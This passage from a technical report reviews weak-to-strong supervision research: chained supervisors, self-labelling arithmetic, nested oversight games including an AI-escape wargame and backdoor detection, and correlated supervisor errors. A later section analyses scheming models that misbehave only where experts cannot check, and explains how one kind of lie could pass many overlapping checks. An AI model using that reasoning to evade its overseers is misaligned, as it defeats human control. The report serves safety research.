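A chain might also affect behaviour that average accuracy doesn't capture. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) trained models on preference data about harmlessness alongside a conflicting goal. Much of the resulting misbehaviour occurred on cases that the strong model understood and the weak supervisor didn't. The paper calls this deception, but acknowledges that for strong models trained without a conflicting goal, it can't fully separate deception from ordinary errors in the weak labels.

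Putting one intermediate model between the weak supervisor and Mistral-7B, the final student, improved accuracy and consistently reduced this kind of misbehaviour, but did not eliminate it. The proposed explanation is that the intermediate model understands some of the cases the weak one misses. Training only on labels that were both correct and confident did not have the same effect. The improvement on preference data contrasts with the earlier result for reward modelling, but the models and training method differed.

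### A model that labels its own harder problems

A single model can supervise itself on progressively harder problems. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, using arithmetic, copying and mazes, where they could set the difficulty exactly. Their main model had 14 million parameters and no pretraining.

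For addition with the digits written in reverse order, the procedure was:

1. Train the model on 2 million correctly labelled sums with up to 16 digits.
2. Have the model answer 50,000 new sums that are one digit longer than any it has trained on.
3. Train it on the original sums and all of its own answers so far, drawing half of each batch from the newest set.
4. Return to step 2 with sums one digit longer.

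The model eventually added numbers of more than 100 digits almost perfectly, without any further correct labels. Reversing the digits makes the task easier because each step of the sum depends on only a few nearby digits.

Ordinary addition was harder. The model started with 10-digit sums, and its performance collapsed within 10 rounds. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche, in which wrong answers at one length make the model worse at the next, so it produces even more of them.

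They found that wrong answers were often too short, so they discarded any answer noticeably shorter than the longest in its batch. With this filter, the model was still more than 98% accurate on 70-digit sums after 60 rounds. Losing even 1% of its remaining accuracy each round would have left it at about 55%. The filter kept errors rare enough that the model did not generalize from them.

Multiplication needed a stronger filter. Without filtering, a model that started from products of two 5-digit numbers reached only 13.7% accuracy on products of two 6-digit numbers after seven rounds. Lee and colleagues then trained five models from different random seeds and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. On products of 5-digit and 6-digit numbers, the individual models averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. With both filters, the models were close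 to perfect on products of two 9-digit numbers by round 31.

When a labeller is usually wrong, voting can still pick out the correct products, but only because the wrong ones rarely match. When the only possible verdicts are "correct" and "incorrect", wrong verdicts often match. If five independent judges were each right 31% of the time on a two-way question, only about 6% of the verdicts shared by four or more would be right. Voting would therefore give a developer much less protection when self-labelling is used to train an evaluator than when it is used to train a model that writes answers.

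Mazes allowed a comparison of voting with a simple program that checks whether each move in a proposed path is allowed and whether the path ends in the right place. Checking the moves helped much more than checking only the endpoint, and voting among three models did about as well as the program.

Lee and colleagues also planted errors to test how many a chain can withstand. The model tolerated errors up to a threshold, beyond which its accuracy on the next length fell sharply. Errors that resembled its natural mistakes, such as dropped digits near the end, did more damage than random answers. The threshold was higher when they planted errors in round 20 than in round 5. When the starting model was weak, training it on more of its own answers made it worse.

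The model didn't correct its earlier mistakes by itself. Its accuracy on the 19-digit sums it had got wrong fell further in later rounds because it kept training on those wrong answers.

As training went on, the model could also handle larger jumps in length, and adding several lengths per round cut the rounds needed for 10-digit multiplication from 41 to 19. But choosing those jumps required correct answers at every step, because the researchers checked which lengths the model already solved with at least 99% accuracy. Pretrained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters could take larger jumps than the small model, and the larger of the two extrapolated further. This suggests that increasing model size and problem difficulty together could reduce the number of steps needed in each, though these tests did not pass labels from a smaller model to a larger one.

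Mathematics questions don't come with an exact measure of difficulty, and models there rely on knowledge from pretraining. Three later experiments give a mixed picture:

- *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes a model that labels unlabelled mathematics problems and trains on the answers its samples agree on. Over three rounds, its labels became more accurate while the problems it selected became harder. Without repeated rounds, label accuracy fell steeply with difficulty.
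- In *D²Evo* (2026), one role of the model writes new questions based on existing ones, and another answers them. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the rate at which the untrained model failed these questions rose from 58.1% in the first round to 73.9% in the third. The answers matched those of GPT-5.2 on 64.5% and 76.5% of them, respectively. However, the solver from the third round appears to have answered all of the questions, so the labels that the first round actually used were probably worse.
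- *VisPlay* (2025) applies a similar method to questions about images. The model's accuracy on the first round's questions rose from 44% to 49%, but the estimated accuracy of its labels fell from 72% to 61% as the questions became harder.

In the image experiment, difficulty rose faster than skill. A developer who looked only at the improving score on old questions would have missed that the newest training data was getting worse.

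### Nested oversight

In nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a stronger untrusted one. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger model. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often this would work.

They set up four games between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it. They measured skill with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. In each game, each model had one rating as overseer and another as opponent. For general ability, they used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They fitted lines relating skill in each game to general ability.

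| Game | The overseer wins if | Estimated success at a 400-point gap | Best number of steps as the gap widens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a hidden enemy | 13.5% | Rises |
| Debate | The judge picks the correct side | 51.7% | Rises |
| Backdoor code | The reviewer detects a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% | Rises to two, then returns to one |
| Wargames | The monitor stops an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% | Rises |

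These success rates use the best number of steps for each game. A judge that guessed would be right in half its debates, so the debate figure is less impressive than it looks. Success rates generally fell further at wider gaps.

Whether extra steps help depends on how the overseer fares against an equally capable opponent. When general ability improves both roles at the same rate, their formula for the chance that all n steps succeed can be written as

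$$p(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(D/n - A)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

D is the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, and A is the overseer's advantage, in points, over an opponent of equal general ability. Adding steps makes each contest easier but also adds contests that the overseer has to win.

| Gap D | Advantage A | Success in one step | Best result with several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
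| 500 | 0 | 5.3% | None better than one step |
| 500 | 200 | 15.1% | 18.4% with two steps |
| 1,500 | 500 | 0.3% | 29.4% with eight steps |

A side with a 500-point advantage beats an otherwise equal opponent about 95% of the time. Without some advantage, adding steps only increases the chance of failure.

The estimates rely on a lot of extrapolation. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377, so the experiments never included a 400-point gap. Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps and multiplied the results as if the steps were independent. They also prompted models to behave deceptively rather than training them to, and no model was trained by its overseer. Catching one backdoor is much easier than making a model trustworthy enough to oversee the next model. The estimates are more useful for comparing games than for predicting whether a real chain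 would work.

One failure ends the chain in nested oversight, whereas in the accuracy example later students could make up for an earlier loss, so a 4-point loss at the first student would lower the final score by only half a point. The accuracy model fits scattered labelling errors, but the oversight model is the safer choice if a student might learn to hide its behaviour from its supervisor.

### Detecting drift and adding trusted labels

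A chain can drift away from what people intended while each model still agrees well with the one before it. The checks below look for this at each rung:

- **Label accuracy on the newest data.** *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes a simple test: in each round, take 200 questions, have the model answer each one 12 times, and compare the majority answers with reference answers. With 200 questions per round, accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 3 points, so a fall of less than 9 points between two rounds could be noise. The developer should also repeat the test on questions of fixed difficulty, to separate a weaker labeller from a harder set of questions.
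- **Students that do worse than their labels.** In the addition experiments, accuracy at the next length was usually lower than the accuracy of the labels that the model had just trained on. This gap appears before the collapse.
- **Very high agreement between student and supervisor.** This check needs no correct answers. A student that agrees with its supervisor on every new item has added nothing. If the supervisor is 70% accurate on items like these and the student agrees with it on 95%, the student must be repeating at least 25 points' worth of its mistakes.
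- **Changes in the form of the answers.** Shorter answers were an early sign of trouble in arithmetic. In other tasks, the sign might be missing steps or a falling share of answers on which independently trained copies agree.

The reference answers in these experiments usually come from a stronger model, such as GPT-5.2. A developer training the strongest model available would need experts to provide them instead, so the first check would work only on rungs where experts can still tell what is right.

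The experiments give conflicting evidence about where in the chain to use a limited number of trusted labels. In the accuracy example, one more point of label accuracy adds half a point to the final score at the last link but only 0.06 at the first supervisor, which favours the top of the chain. But the addition model tolerated fewer errors in early rounds than in later ones, which favours the bottom. The results probably differ because the addition model learned everything from its labels, while a large pretrained model mainly needs them to show which of its abilities to use.

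For a pretrained model, a sensible default is to collect fresh labels at the highest difficulty level that experts can still judge, and to hold some of them out for testing. Li and Cai's theory gives some reason to think a small number could be enough. For the linear students they study, the number of correct labels needed depends on what the weak labels leave unresolved rather than on the size of the student's representation. They don't address chains, but items on which successive models disagree are a natural place to look for unresolved questions.

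If a check fails, adding correct labels may not be enough, because the model will keep training on its old mistakes. The developer should go back to the last model that passed, discard the labels produced after it, and relabel the failed rung with expert help or a smaller increase in difficulty. The equivalent for nested oversight is to have people test an intermediate model directly before it oversees anything. In the two-step example above, each contest has a 43% chance of success, so both succeed 18% of the time. If people could confirm that the first had succeeded, the chance that the whole chain succeeds would rise to 43%, but more than half of the attempts would stop at that check.

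## Whether the methods fail on the same problems

Each combination so far adds a second source of supervision to the first, such as a critic to a judge or weak labels to trusted easy ones. The second source helps to the extent that it is wrong on different items. If both sources are wrong on the same items, their agreement looks like confirmation, and the extra supervision doesn't correct the mistakes.

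### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose two sources label solutions to hard problems as correct or incorrect. Each gets 20% of them wrong, and the developer trains only on the labels they agree on. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of solutions and both are right on 64%. They therefore agree on 68% of solutions, and 4/68, or 5.9%, of the agreed labels are wrong.

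If the errors have correlation ρ and both sources have error rate e, the share of items on which both are wrong is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e^2 + \rho\,e(1-e)$$

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Sources agree | Agreed labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 68% | 5.9% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 76% | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 84% | 14.3% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 92% | 17.4% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 20% |

With a correlation of 0.5, keeping only agreed labels cuts the error rate by less than a third, compared with about 70% when the errors are independent. Sending the disagreements to experts doesn't solve this. At a correlation of 0.5, the experts would have half as much work as with independent sources (16% of items instead of 32%), but three times as many errors would remain. A developer who tracked only the experts' workload would wrongly think the second source was doing well.

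The agreement rate doesn't determine the correlation either. Two sources that agree on 84% of items might each be wrong on 20% with a correlation of 0.5, in which case 14.3% of the agreed labels are wrong. They could also be independent and each wrong on only 8.8%, in which case 0.9% of the agreed labels are wrong. Li and Cai warn about unlabelled data for the same reason. If the truth changes and every supervisor's error changes by the opposite amount, the labels stay the same, so unlabelled data can never show the part of the errors that all supervisors share.

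### Where shared errors come from

Two sources of supervision that have nothing else in common will still make correlated errors if they find the same problems hard. Suppose each source is always right on the easier half of the problems and wrong on 40% of the harder half, and their mistakes on any given problem are independent. Each is wrong on 20% of all problems and both are wrong on 8%, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25. Replacing one source with another model of similar ability won't remove this correlation. A source that finds different problems hard might, such as a program that runs tests.

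In many experiments, the debaters, critics and students are copies of one pretrained model, so they have the same gaps in their knowledge.

**Some features predict the labels only on easy problems.** Teachers who mark easy problems may rarely see a long, well-organised solution that is wrong, so an evaluator trained on their marks can learn to reward length. Consistency methods can pick up such features too. In stress tests by Canavan and colleagues, most of these methods picked up political leaning.

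**Human misconceptions** can affect every source of supervision at once. The same people may write the easy labels and judge the debates, and the model was pretrained on text by people who share their beliefs. Burns and colleagues warn that their experiments may understate this problem. Their student models never learned to imitate small models during pretraining, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, including their mistakes.

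### Errors that a student can predict

Burns and colleagues tested how much the pattern of errors matters by making several sets of weak labels with the same error rate. They started from correct labels and flipped those for random items, the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, the items the strong ceiling model was least confident about, or the items it was most confidently right about. PGR varied greatly between these sets. Students quickly learned the errors on long prompts, but when the errors were random, their accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

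Burns and colleagues showed why with a simpler version of the test. They trained weak supervisors on only some of a model's internal features for the SciQ science questions. The student could use all the features, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly, and it barely improved on its supervisor. The researchers then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct labels, flipping some at random until the accuracy was the same, and the student did substantially better than its labels. A developer therefore can't tell from a supervisor's accuracy alone whether the student will inherit its errors.

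The confidence loss reduces this copying, and in a few settings the student agreed with its supervisor less often than with the truth. But the loss can't remove a mistake the student already shared with its supervisor.

### Easy labels and hard problems

A model trained on trusted easy labels has no label errors to copy, but it can still fail on the same problems as a weak supervisor. In their chess tests, Burns and colleagues used puzzles with Elo ratings based on how often people solved them. They fine-tuned models on 50,000 correctly labelled puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1,300 (the lowest cutoff left only 25,000 puzzles), and tested the models on puzzles rated 2,000 or more.

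Averaged over all test puzzles, the fine-tuned models beat the untuned ones, and they often improved on puzzles rated 1,500 or higher. On the hard set, they did about the same as the untuned models or slightly worse. Since every training label was correct, the choice of puzzles must have caused the failure. Weak labels also did badly in chess when the supervisor was small, so a developer who combined the two methods would probably find both failing on the hardest puzzles, though nobody has measured the overlap. The ratings are also imperfect, because they describe a whole sequence of moves and the models predicted only the first.

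Burns and colleagues got better results on language tasks. They had GPT-4 rank questions by difficulty and trained models on the easiest 30% or 50%. But GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as harder, even when the extra context made them easier for small models. If the ranking was noisy, the "easy" set contained some hard questions, which would make the easy-to-hard transfer look better than it was.

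*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies misleading features more directly. Its running example is a classifier of cows and camels. Most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts, so a model can do well by relying on the background, but it then fails on the minority of animals in unusual places. The supervisor learns from labelled data, and the student trains on the supervisor's labels for data with a different share of minority items.

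When the two shares are equal, the student always beats its supervisor, given enough data. When they differ, the student can fail to do so even with unlimited data, and its advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference. The shares are likely to differ between trusted easy labels and unlabelled hard items. For example, if long solutions are right on 90% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, the minority share rises from 10% to 40%.

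The proof covers linear regression on fixed features, and assumes that both models can represent the right answer and differ only in how much data they need to find it. In that setting, the student gains more when its representation of the background differs from the supervisor's, which fits the idea that a second source is useful when its errors are different. As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose retraining the student on the items it is most confident about, with a loss that tolerates wrong labels. This improved results on several image benchmarks and 10 pairs of models, and it doesn't require anyone to know which items are in the minority. Because it relies on confidence, it probably won't help with errors that both models make confidently.

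Jeon and colleagues trained supervisors on ordinary photographs and had them label corrupted ones to train a student. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption. Twenty weak models that differed only in their random seed also varied much more in accuracy on unfamiliar data than on familiar data.

Jeon and colleagues use this variation in a method called RAVEN. The student first trains only on items where all the weak models agree, then learns how much weight to give each model. By the end of training, it usually gave the most weight to the most accurate model, without seeing any ground-truth labels. The first stage is a version of the agreement filter in the table above, so it lets through more wrong labels when the weak models' errors overlap more. Changing the random seed is an easy way to vary the weak models, but they still share the same architecture,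 training data and systematic errors.

### How much models' errors overlap

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the overlap across many language models. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), compares how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

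Here c_obs is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities that the models give to each answer, and c_exp is the agreement expected by chance. A CAPA of zero means the models agree no more than expected by chance. On questions with several options, two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. For two-way verdicts from equally accurate sources, CAPA equals the error correlation used earlier. In the earlier example, it is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The chance term depends on accuracy, so calculating CAPA requires knowing the correct answers.

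Goel and colleagues first tested whether overlap affects judging by having nine models judge other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled its own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge after controlling for accuracy. Choosing a different model as the critic is therefore not enough to catch errors that the judge would miss.

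They then ran weak-to-strong training with the confidence loss on 15 language tasks, using four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students of 7 to 9 billion. The more the supervisor's errors resembled the untrained student's, the less the student gained (a correlation of −0.85). Much of this correlation reflects the accuracy gap between the two models. After controlling for that gap, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation.

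| Average over 180 runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Strong model trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Estimated ceiling, using what either the supervisor or the strong model knows | 89.2% |

If the last row counts every item that at least one of the two got right, then the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct labels were both wrong on 10.8% of items, compared with 2.8% if their errors were independent. The implied error correlation is about 0.57. Keeping only the labels they agreed on would have barely lowered the error rate, from 13.7% for all of the strong model's labels to 12.4%. The correlation is a rough estimate because averaging over tasks of different difficulty inflates it, but it is closer to the middle of the earlier table than to the top.

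The supervisor and the strong model trained on correct labels still each solved some problems that the other got wrong. Students trained on weak labels were right on 71.9% of the problems that only that strong model solved, but on 42.2% of those that only the supervisor solved.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two multiple-choice benchmarks. They grouped the models by accuracy and measured how much each one's errors overlapped with those of other developers' models in the same group. The overlap was greater among more capable models. It was only slightly greater on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain the trend. The trend also seemed to hold for models with a different architecture (Mamba), and it was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

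This is a problem for combinations that rely on variety, because supervision has to work best for the most capable models. But the evidence is correlational, covers only multiple-choice questions and uses models from early 2025 or before. Showing that similarity causes the losses would require making a model less similar without making it worse, which Goel and colleagues call an open problem.

### When pretraining corrects the supervisor

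If the student shares its supervisor's errors, the main hope is that pretraining gave the student a better starting point. Two 2026 theory papers give conditions under which this works.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume that the right answer depends on a single direction in the data. The supervisor uses a direction that is somewhat off. They represent pretraining by principal component analysis, and the student starts at the most prominent direction it finds. They prove that the student stays close to the truth while it trains on weak labels if four conditions hold:

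- The prominent direction is strong enough to stand out from noise in the pretraining data.
- It lies close enough to the true direction.
- The supervisor's systematic bias is small enough.
- The student learns in small steps.

Their bound on the student's squared distance from the truth falls during training towards

$$\frac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}$$

where δ is the step size, G measures noise in the training updates, μ measures how strongly the loss pulls the student towards the truth, and φ is the supervisor's bias. Smaller steps shrink the first term. More training doesn't shrink the second, and doubling the supervisor's bias quadruples it. A student that starts at a random point makes no progress on the kind of task they study, even with correct labels.

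The second condition matters most for shared errors. If the most prominent direction in the pretraining data reflects a popular misconception, the student starts in the wrong place, and weak labels from people with the same misconception won't correct it. The theorem explains how a student can end up close to the truth, but it doesn't guarantee that the student will be better than its supervisor, because it doesn't compare the two directly.

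Yao and colleagues checked this general pattern on 154 saved checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B, training each on preference labels from a 1-billion-parameter supervisor. Early checkpoints did poorly, later ones outperformed the supervisor, and then the gains levelled off. They attribute the plateau to errors in the weak labels. Another possible explanation is that further pretraining no longer taught the models anything relevant to the two tasks, harmlessness and helpfulness.

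*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) assumes a student with more prior knowledge. The reward is a sum of several tasks, each depending on one direction, and pretraining has already narrowed each direction to a small region of the space. The paper also assumes that the weak model's features point almost exactly the right way, that nearly all training examples come from the relevant region, and that the target function is symmetric. Under these assumptions, the student finds the right direction from relatively few examples and keeps its other abilities.

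However, the accuracy the theorem guarantees is limited by the weak model's own error. The theorem shows that the student needs fewer examples than the supervisor did, but not that it becomes more accurate than the supervisor. Awano and Suzuki tested this only on synthetic data with small networks. In both papers, pretraining reduces what the student has to learn from the weak labels, but a systematic bias in those labels still limits the student's guaranteed accuracy.

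### When the model chooses where to fail

The arithmetic above assumes that a developer can estimate the overlap on items with known answers and apply it to the rest. That assumption fails if the model chooses where to be wrong. As Ansh warns about training in checkable fields, a deceptive model could behave well wherever experts can check, and a critic copied from it might keep quiet about its lies elsewhere. The measured error correlation could then be zero while the correlation on items experts can't check is close to 1.

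In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike worries that a superhuman model should be able to work out when its developers are taking the "leap of faith", which makes this a natural point for it to turn on them. He suggests that developers might still check a few such cases at great expense. If the model couldn't tell which cases they would check, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of exposing a model that misbehaves on 1% of items. But developers can't check problems that are beyond every expert, and a deceptive model would choose to misbehave on those.

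Ansh proposes judging every method in two settings. In the first, developers are not worried about scheming, meaning that a model deliberately works against its overseers. They can then compare methods by sandwiching, with the correct answers held back for scoring. In the second, they assume that the strongest models are scheming in whatever way most damages the method. A red team trains copies of the model to undermine the method, and the method's designers must show that it still works with those copies.

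A method can do well in the first setting and fail completely in the second. Weak-to-strong training is especially vulnerable because it relies on the student's knowledge to correct errors in its labels, and a scheming student has no reason to cooperate. One commenter on Ansh's post expects some scalable oversight methods to pass the adversarial test, but no weak-to-strong techniques. Ansh considers the test too harsh on techniques that read a model's internals, since the red team may reshape those internals in ways that a real schemer probably couldn't. He still doesn't see how developers could become confident that weak-to-strong techniques work on scheming models. Burns and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that pretrained models are not deceptive before fine-tuning, which they list among the assumptions that need validation.

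Leike replies that developers can use many checks at once. They can compare a model's answer with its answers to parts of the task, its own critiques, and its answers to the same question asked differently. They can also compare it with the answers of copies trained on human labels, interpretability findings about the model, the rules of logic and probability, and the model's own reading of its instructions. Each check makes lying harder, so developers need only use enough of them that passing them all while lying would take more capability than their best models have.

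How well this works depends on how often the checks miss the same lies. If each of these seven checks misses half of all lies, and the misses are independent, a lie passes all seven 0.8% of the time. But suppose one kind of lie, making up 10% of the total, passes every check. If each check still misses half of all lies overall, and its misses on the other lies are independent, the chance rises to 10.3%. Adding more checks that miss the same kind of lie cannot bring it below 10%.

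A model could plausibly lie in this way by answering every question as a well-informed person would. Its answers to the parts would usually fit its answer to the whole, because both would come from the same person's beliefs. Rephrasing the question wouldn't change the answers, and copies of the model could give the same ones without communicating. Copies trained on human labels may well have learned to predict human opinion too. Logic checks would catch contradictions in people's beliefs, but a capable model could remove those from its answers. Interpretability has the best chance of catching this lie, provided researchers developed their tools on questions where human opinion and the truth differ.

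Each new check barely raises the capability needed for a lie like this, because one story satisfies most of them. The lie may not take much capability to begin with, since predicting what people would say is close to what pretraining teaches. A model could even fail this way without intending to deceive, if human labels taught it to report human beliefs. Leike's argument is stronger for checks that would each require a different lie, such as running the model's code against a hidden test and using an interpretability tool to look for signs of deception.

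## Testing whether a combination beats its parts

When two methods make the same mistakes, combining them gains less than their separate results suggest. The direct way to measure the gain from combining them is to train students with and without each method and compare the results. Published experiments often leave out some of these runs. For instance, Lang and colleagues tested debate with an ensemble of weak models but did not test the ensemble without debate.

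### Four runs

The smallest complete experiment has four runs: neither method, each method alone, and both. Suppose the methods are debate-assisted labelling and the confidence loss. The run with neither is then plain training on the weak supervisor's unaided labels. These invented figures are the students' accuracies:

| | Plain training | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided labels | 70% | 75% |
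| Debate-assisted labels | 74% | 77% |

Debate alone gains 4 points and the confidence loss alone gains 5. If the gains simply added up, the student with both would reach 79%. The difference between the actual result and that prediction is the interaction:

$$77 - 74 - 75 + 70 = -2$$

The gains therefore partly overlap. Debate adds 4 points for a student with plain training but only 2 for one also trained with the confidence loss. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* (Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines an interaction in medical trials as one treatment's effect depending on whether patients also receive the other.

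The combination still beats the better single method by 2 points, so a negative interaction isn't a reason to drop it. A developer choosing between methods needs that comparison. The interaction is evidence about whether the methods fix different errors, but it is imperfect evidence because a ceiling can also make the interaction negative. If the strong ceiling is 78%, the student can't reach 79% however different the two methods' errors are. The size of the interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. Debate alone removes 13% of the errors and the confidence loss removes 17%. If each removed the same share when combined, accuracy would be 78.3%, so the shortfall on that scale is only 1.3 points.

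With 2,000 test items and independent errors between runs, the interaction has a standard error of about 2 points, so the true interaction could easily be zero even though the estimate is −2. An 80% chance of a significant result for an interaction of that size would take about 15,000 items. Testing all four students on the same items reduces the noise, but the developer also needs to train each student with several seeds, because more test items can't average out differences between training runs.

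*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that in a balanced experiment, the estimated interaction has twice the standard error of a method's average effect. The confidence loss adds 4 points on average (5 without debate, 3 with it). The interaction is 2 points, half as large, so measuring it with the same relative precision takes 16 times as much data. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect would have only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. If it found a significant interaction, the estimate would on average be more than three times too large. Kahan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction with a confidence interval, which also helps keep readers from taking a non-significant interaction as evidence that the gains add up.

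Large positive interactions may be rare. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) tested all 16 combinations of four features in a system that looks up documents before answering questions. Only one of 11 interactions had a confidence interval that excluded zero, and that interaction was negative. Supervision methods may behave differently, but a claim that two of them work much better together than separately needs strong evidence.

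Testing every combination of methods takes twice as many runs for each method added. Adding or removing one method at a time takes fewer runs, but *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) points out that this can't separate each component's own effect from its interactions. The paper tested four components with eight runs instead of 16. This design measures each component's effect well but can't tell some pairs' interactions apart, so it suits a first search better than a test of one particular combination.

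### What makes the comparison fair

A combination usually uses more compute than either method alone, which could explain why it does better. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared debate among copies of a model with a single answer from that model, across 23 small models. Debate scored 3.3 points higher on GSM8K and 6.6 points higher on MMLU, but it had no advantage over a majority vote of nine independent answers, which used the same budget. *PACE* (2026) lists several other audits in which debate's advantage shrinks or vanishes under matched budgets. These studies used debate to answer questions rather than to label data for a stronger model, but the same concern applies to a labelling procedure that generates several arguments per item.

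Matching budgets therefore requires a fifth run that gives the best single method the combination's whole budget, for example by averaging more weak models. This run can't replace one of the original four, because the interaction is meaningful only if each method stays the same in every run that uses it. If the confidence loss reaches 77% with the larger budget, the developer has no reason to add debate.

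Tuning and labels also count as budget. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), which tests components of a recommendation system, trains every combination independently with the same total optimization budget. In a comparison of supervision methods, every method and combination should also get the same number of hyperparameter trials and access to the same trusted labels. If the combination uses 500 expert labels to choose a filtering threshold, each single method should have access to 500 too, even if it can only use them as extra training data.

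The four runs need to be compared with the weak supervisor, the strong ceiling, and the strong model given a carefully written prompt before any training. Without the prompted baseline, a developer could credit supervision with abilities that a better prompt would have brought out. It is also risky to assume that a method from an earlier paper works by itself. When EleutherAI tried several modifications to weak-to-strong training, only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

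Another useful control is a fake component that should have no effect. *CAFE* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) tested its evaluation software on a question-answering system with a step that returned every answer unchanged, and the software correctly found no effect. For debate, the equivalent would be transcripts of the same length from debates about unrelated questions. These contain no relevant information, so any improvement must come from something other than the arguments.

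Finally, the developer should calculate the interaction separately for easy and hard problems. The averages in the example could come from these results, with equal numbers of each:

| | Neither | Debate | Confidence loss | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 88% | 91% | 93% | 96% | 0 |
| Hard problems | 52% | 57% | 57% | 58% | −4 |
| All problems | 70% | 74% | 75% | 77% | −2 |

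The combination beats the better single method by 3 points on easy problems, which people could have labelled themselves, but by only 1 point on hard ones.

### Anthropic's test-bed

Few public experiments include both a difficulty gap and a supervisor gap. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports one. The paper is the technical account of the Anthropic study described earlier, in which Claude agents searched for better weak-to-strong methods. The experiment has three tasks, each a choice between two verdicts.

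| Task | Source of training data and first test set | Source of second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better chat answer | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Checking mathematics solutions | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Checking programs | TACO, easy to medium problems | TACO, medium-hard to very hard problems |

The coding task contains both gaps. The strong model trains on labels from a weak model that learned to check programs for easier problems, and the second test set contains harder problems. Wen and colleagues included equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs at each difficulty level, so that a model couldn't do well by assuming that programs for hard problems are wrong. However, they report a single PGR for coding, and their test data includes both sets, so the score doesn't separate progress on hard problems from progress on easier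 ones.

The weak supervisor is Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student is Qwen3-4B-Base. The researchers chose them because the gap between them is large, the weak model does better than guessing, and each training run takes less than two hours. Two of the researchers then spent seven days tuning four existing methods:

- **Weak labels:** plain training on all of the supervisor's labels.
- **Confident weak labels:** training only on those the supervisor is surest about.
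- **Unsupervised elicitation:** a method that starts from the strong model's own untrained predictions.
- **Critic training:** reinforcement learning that teaches the strong model to write critiques that help the weak one judge.

The best PGR on the chat task was 0.23. These baselines cover several of the families of methods in this report, but each tests one method alone. The human side of the experiment therefore includes the single-method runs of a factorial design but not the combined run.

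### What the agents combined

The nine Claude agents then worked on the chat task for five days, or about 800 hours in total, and cost about $18,000. Each had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction, and they shared findings and code. They could submit predictions to a scoring server without limit. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. According to Anthropic, agents without separate starting directions settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human baseline.

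Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93, but not the one that scored 0.97. The 0.93 method combines weak labels, a consistency method, a kind of filter and an ensemble:

1. Train a Contrast-Consistent Search probe on the strong model's activations, without labels. Use the weak labels only to decide which end of the probe's direction means "better".
2. Compare the probe's verdicts with the weak labels. Give items where they agree more weight, and sharply reduce the weight of the rest.
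3. Fine-tune the strong model on the weak labels, sampling items according to these weights.
4. Make small random changes to the fine-tuned weights and move towards the changes that make the model's verdicts more confident and more consistent when the two answers swap places. This step uses no labels.
5. Repeat the procedure with 16 random seeds and average the predictions, leaving out extreme ones.

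A model that always prefers the longer answer would also do well in step 4, so only the earlier training on weak labels steers the search away from such rules.

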